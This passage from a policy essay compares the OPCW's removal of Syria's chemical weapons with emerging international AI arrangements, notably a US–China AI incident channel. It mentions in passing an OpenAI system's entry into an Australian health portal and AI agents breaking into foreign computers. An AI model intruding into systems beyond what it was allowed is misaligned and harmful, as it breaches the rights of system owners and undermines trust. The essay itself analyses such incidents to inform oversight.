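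On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad and threatened air strikes. Russia, Assad's main ally, proposed that he give up his chemical weapons instead, and on 14 September the two powers agreed on a timetable. On 27 September, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the UN Security Council adopted it.

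The OPCW, founded in 1997, already had inspectors, laboratories and a treaty that Syria could join. Its inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October 2013. Syria destroyed its equipment for making and filling chemical weapons by the deadline of 1 November. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and Danish and Norwegian ships carried most of them from the port of Latakia. Syria missed the 31 December deadline for the most dangerous chemicals and another deadline in February. The last shipment left during the civil war on 23 June 2014, 269 days after the Security Council's vote.

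This fits the Chatham House argument for relying on existing institutions, but the OPCW would have made no progress without the threat of force and Russia's pressure on its ally Syria. The resolution bound Syria, but punishing violations would have required another resolution, which Russia could veto.

The inspectors could remove only what Syria declared or what they found themselves. In April 2017, sarin killed about 90 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 other sites might have had links to the weapons programme. Removing 1,300 tonnes of poison was still worthwhile. Inspectors looking for undeclared copies of an AI model would have the same difficulty, and the copies would fit on a few disks.

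### What governments have built for AI

Three international arrangements for AI come closest to the tasks of testing, assessment and emergency warning.

| | Who can call a meeting | Who can decide | What binds anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national testing institutes | Its members, with UK AISI as coordinator | Each government, for its own institute | No law, only a shared statement of aims |
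| UN scientific panel | Its two co-chairs, with help from UN staff | The panel, on the content of its reports | Its own working rules, but no duty on states or companies |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments together | The two governments, and in practice their presidents | A political promise |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests on the same models in different languages to see whether they get comparable results. Any agreement that depends on test scores will need this work. The network cannot require a developer to hand over a model or halt one, and China is not a member.

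The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve three-year terms as individuals. The panel summarises research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Its yearly report goes to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

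The panel's reports are not allowed to recommend particular policies. The ozone panels also leave the choice to governments, but those governments can then vote to change a binding limit, whereas the AI dialogue can't adopt one. China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has said his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A UN agreement that includes both countries therefore looks unlikely for now.

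### A line between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have been more willing to talk to each other directly. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue under their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 25 September, they announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, and a separate channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

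Neither statement gives much more detail. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

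The teletype hotline between Washington and Moscow is a useful comparison. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963 with an annex that specified the cables, the machines and who would supply them, and the line opened 71 days later. By 17 November the United States and China had had 53 days. Officials using an AI channel would have a harder job, though, because they must first work out whether an AI system caused the trouble and whose it was.

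VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several experts' views on what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

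OpenAI's entry into the Australian health portal would probably have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's, because there is no sign that it injured anyone or did serious economic damage. Triolo's threshold would bring more alerts, including trivial ones, but officials could apply it before anyone knows the extent of the harm. If a government waits until it can measure the harm, the other country may find the intruder before the alert is sent.

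Companies' reports to their own government probably matter more than the line between governments. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded. If the victim had been a Chinese agency, the US government could not have warned Beijing during that time unless OpenAI had first told Washington. In the autumn, Jay Clayton's task force was still considering whether to make such reports mandatory.

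Secrecy will also limit the channel. An alert may reveal what a model can do, or how one country watches the other's networks. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects such information. A first message could therefore leave out the model's design and give only the affected systems, the time, any signs that would help the other side find the intruder, and a person to call.

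Before Trump's trip to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump said that minimal safeguards would be good, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

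Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, so commanders on either side would struggle to say what it requires. The September announcement had also promised another round of the AI dialogue by November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session, although the presidents' conversation may have served as that round.

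Trade talks are a useful channel for the dialogue because trade officials meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the dialogue. Chinese officials have refused calls in a crisis before. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined to speak to his American counterpart.

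The incident channel should therefore have its own duty officers, who answer even when trade relations are poor. They would also need routine contact, so that silence means something has gone wrong. Operators of the Washington–Moscow line exchange test messages every hour. For AI, one message a week would be a reasonable start. The two sides could also simulate an incident every few months to see how long each takes to find the right engineer.
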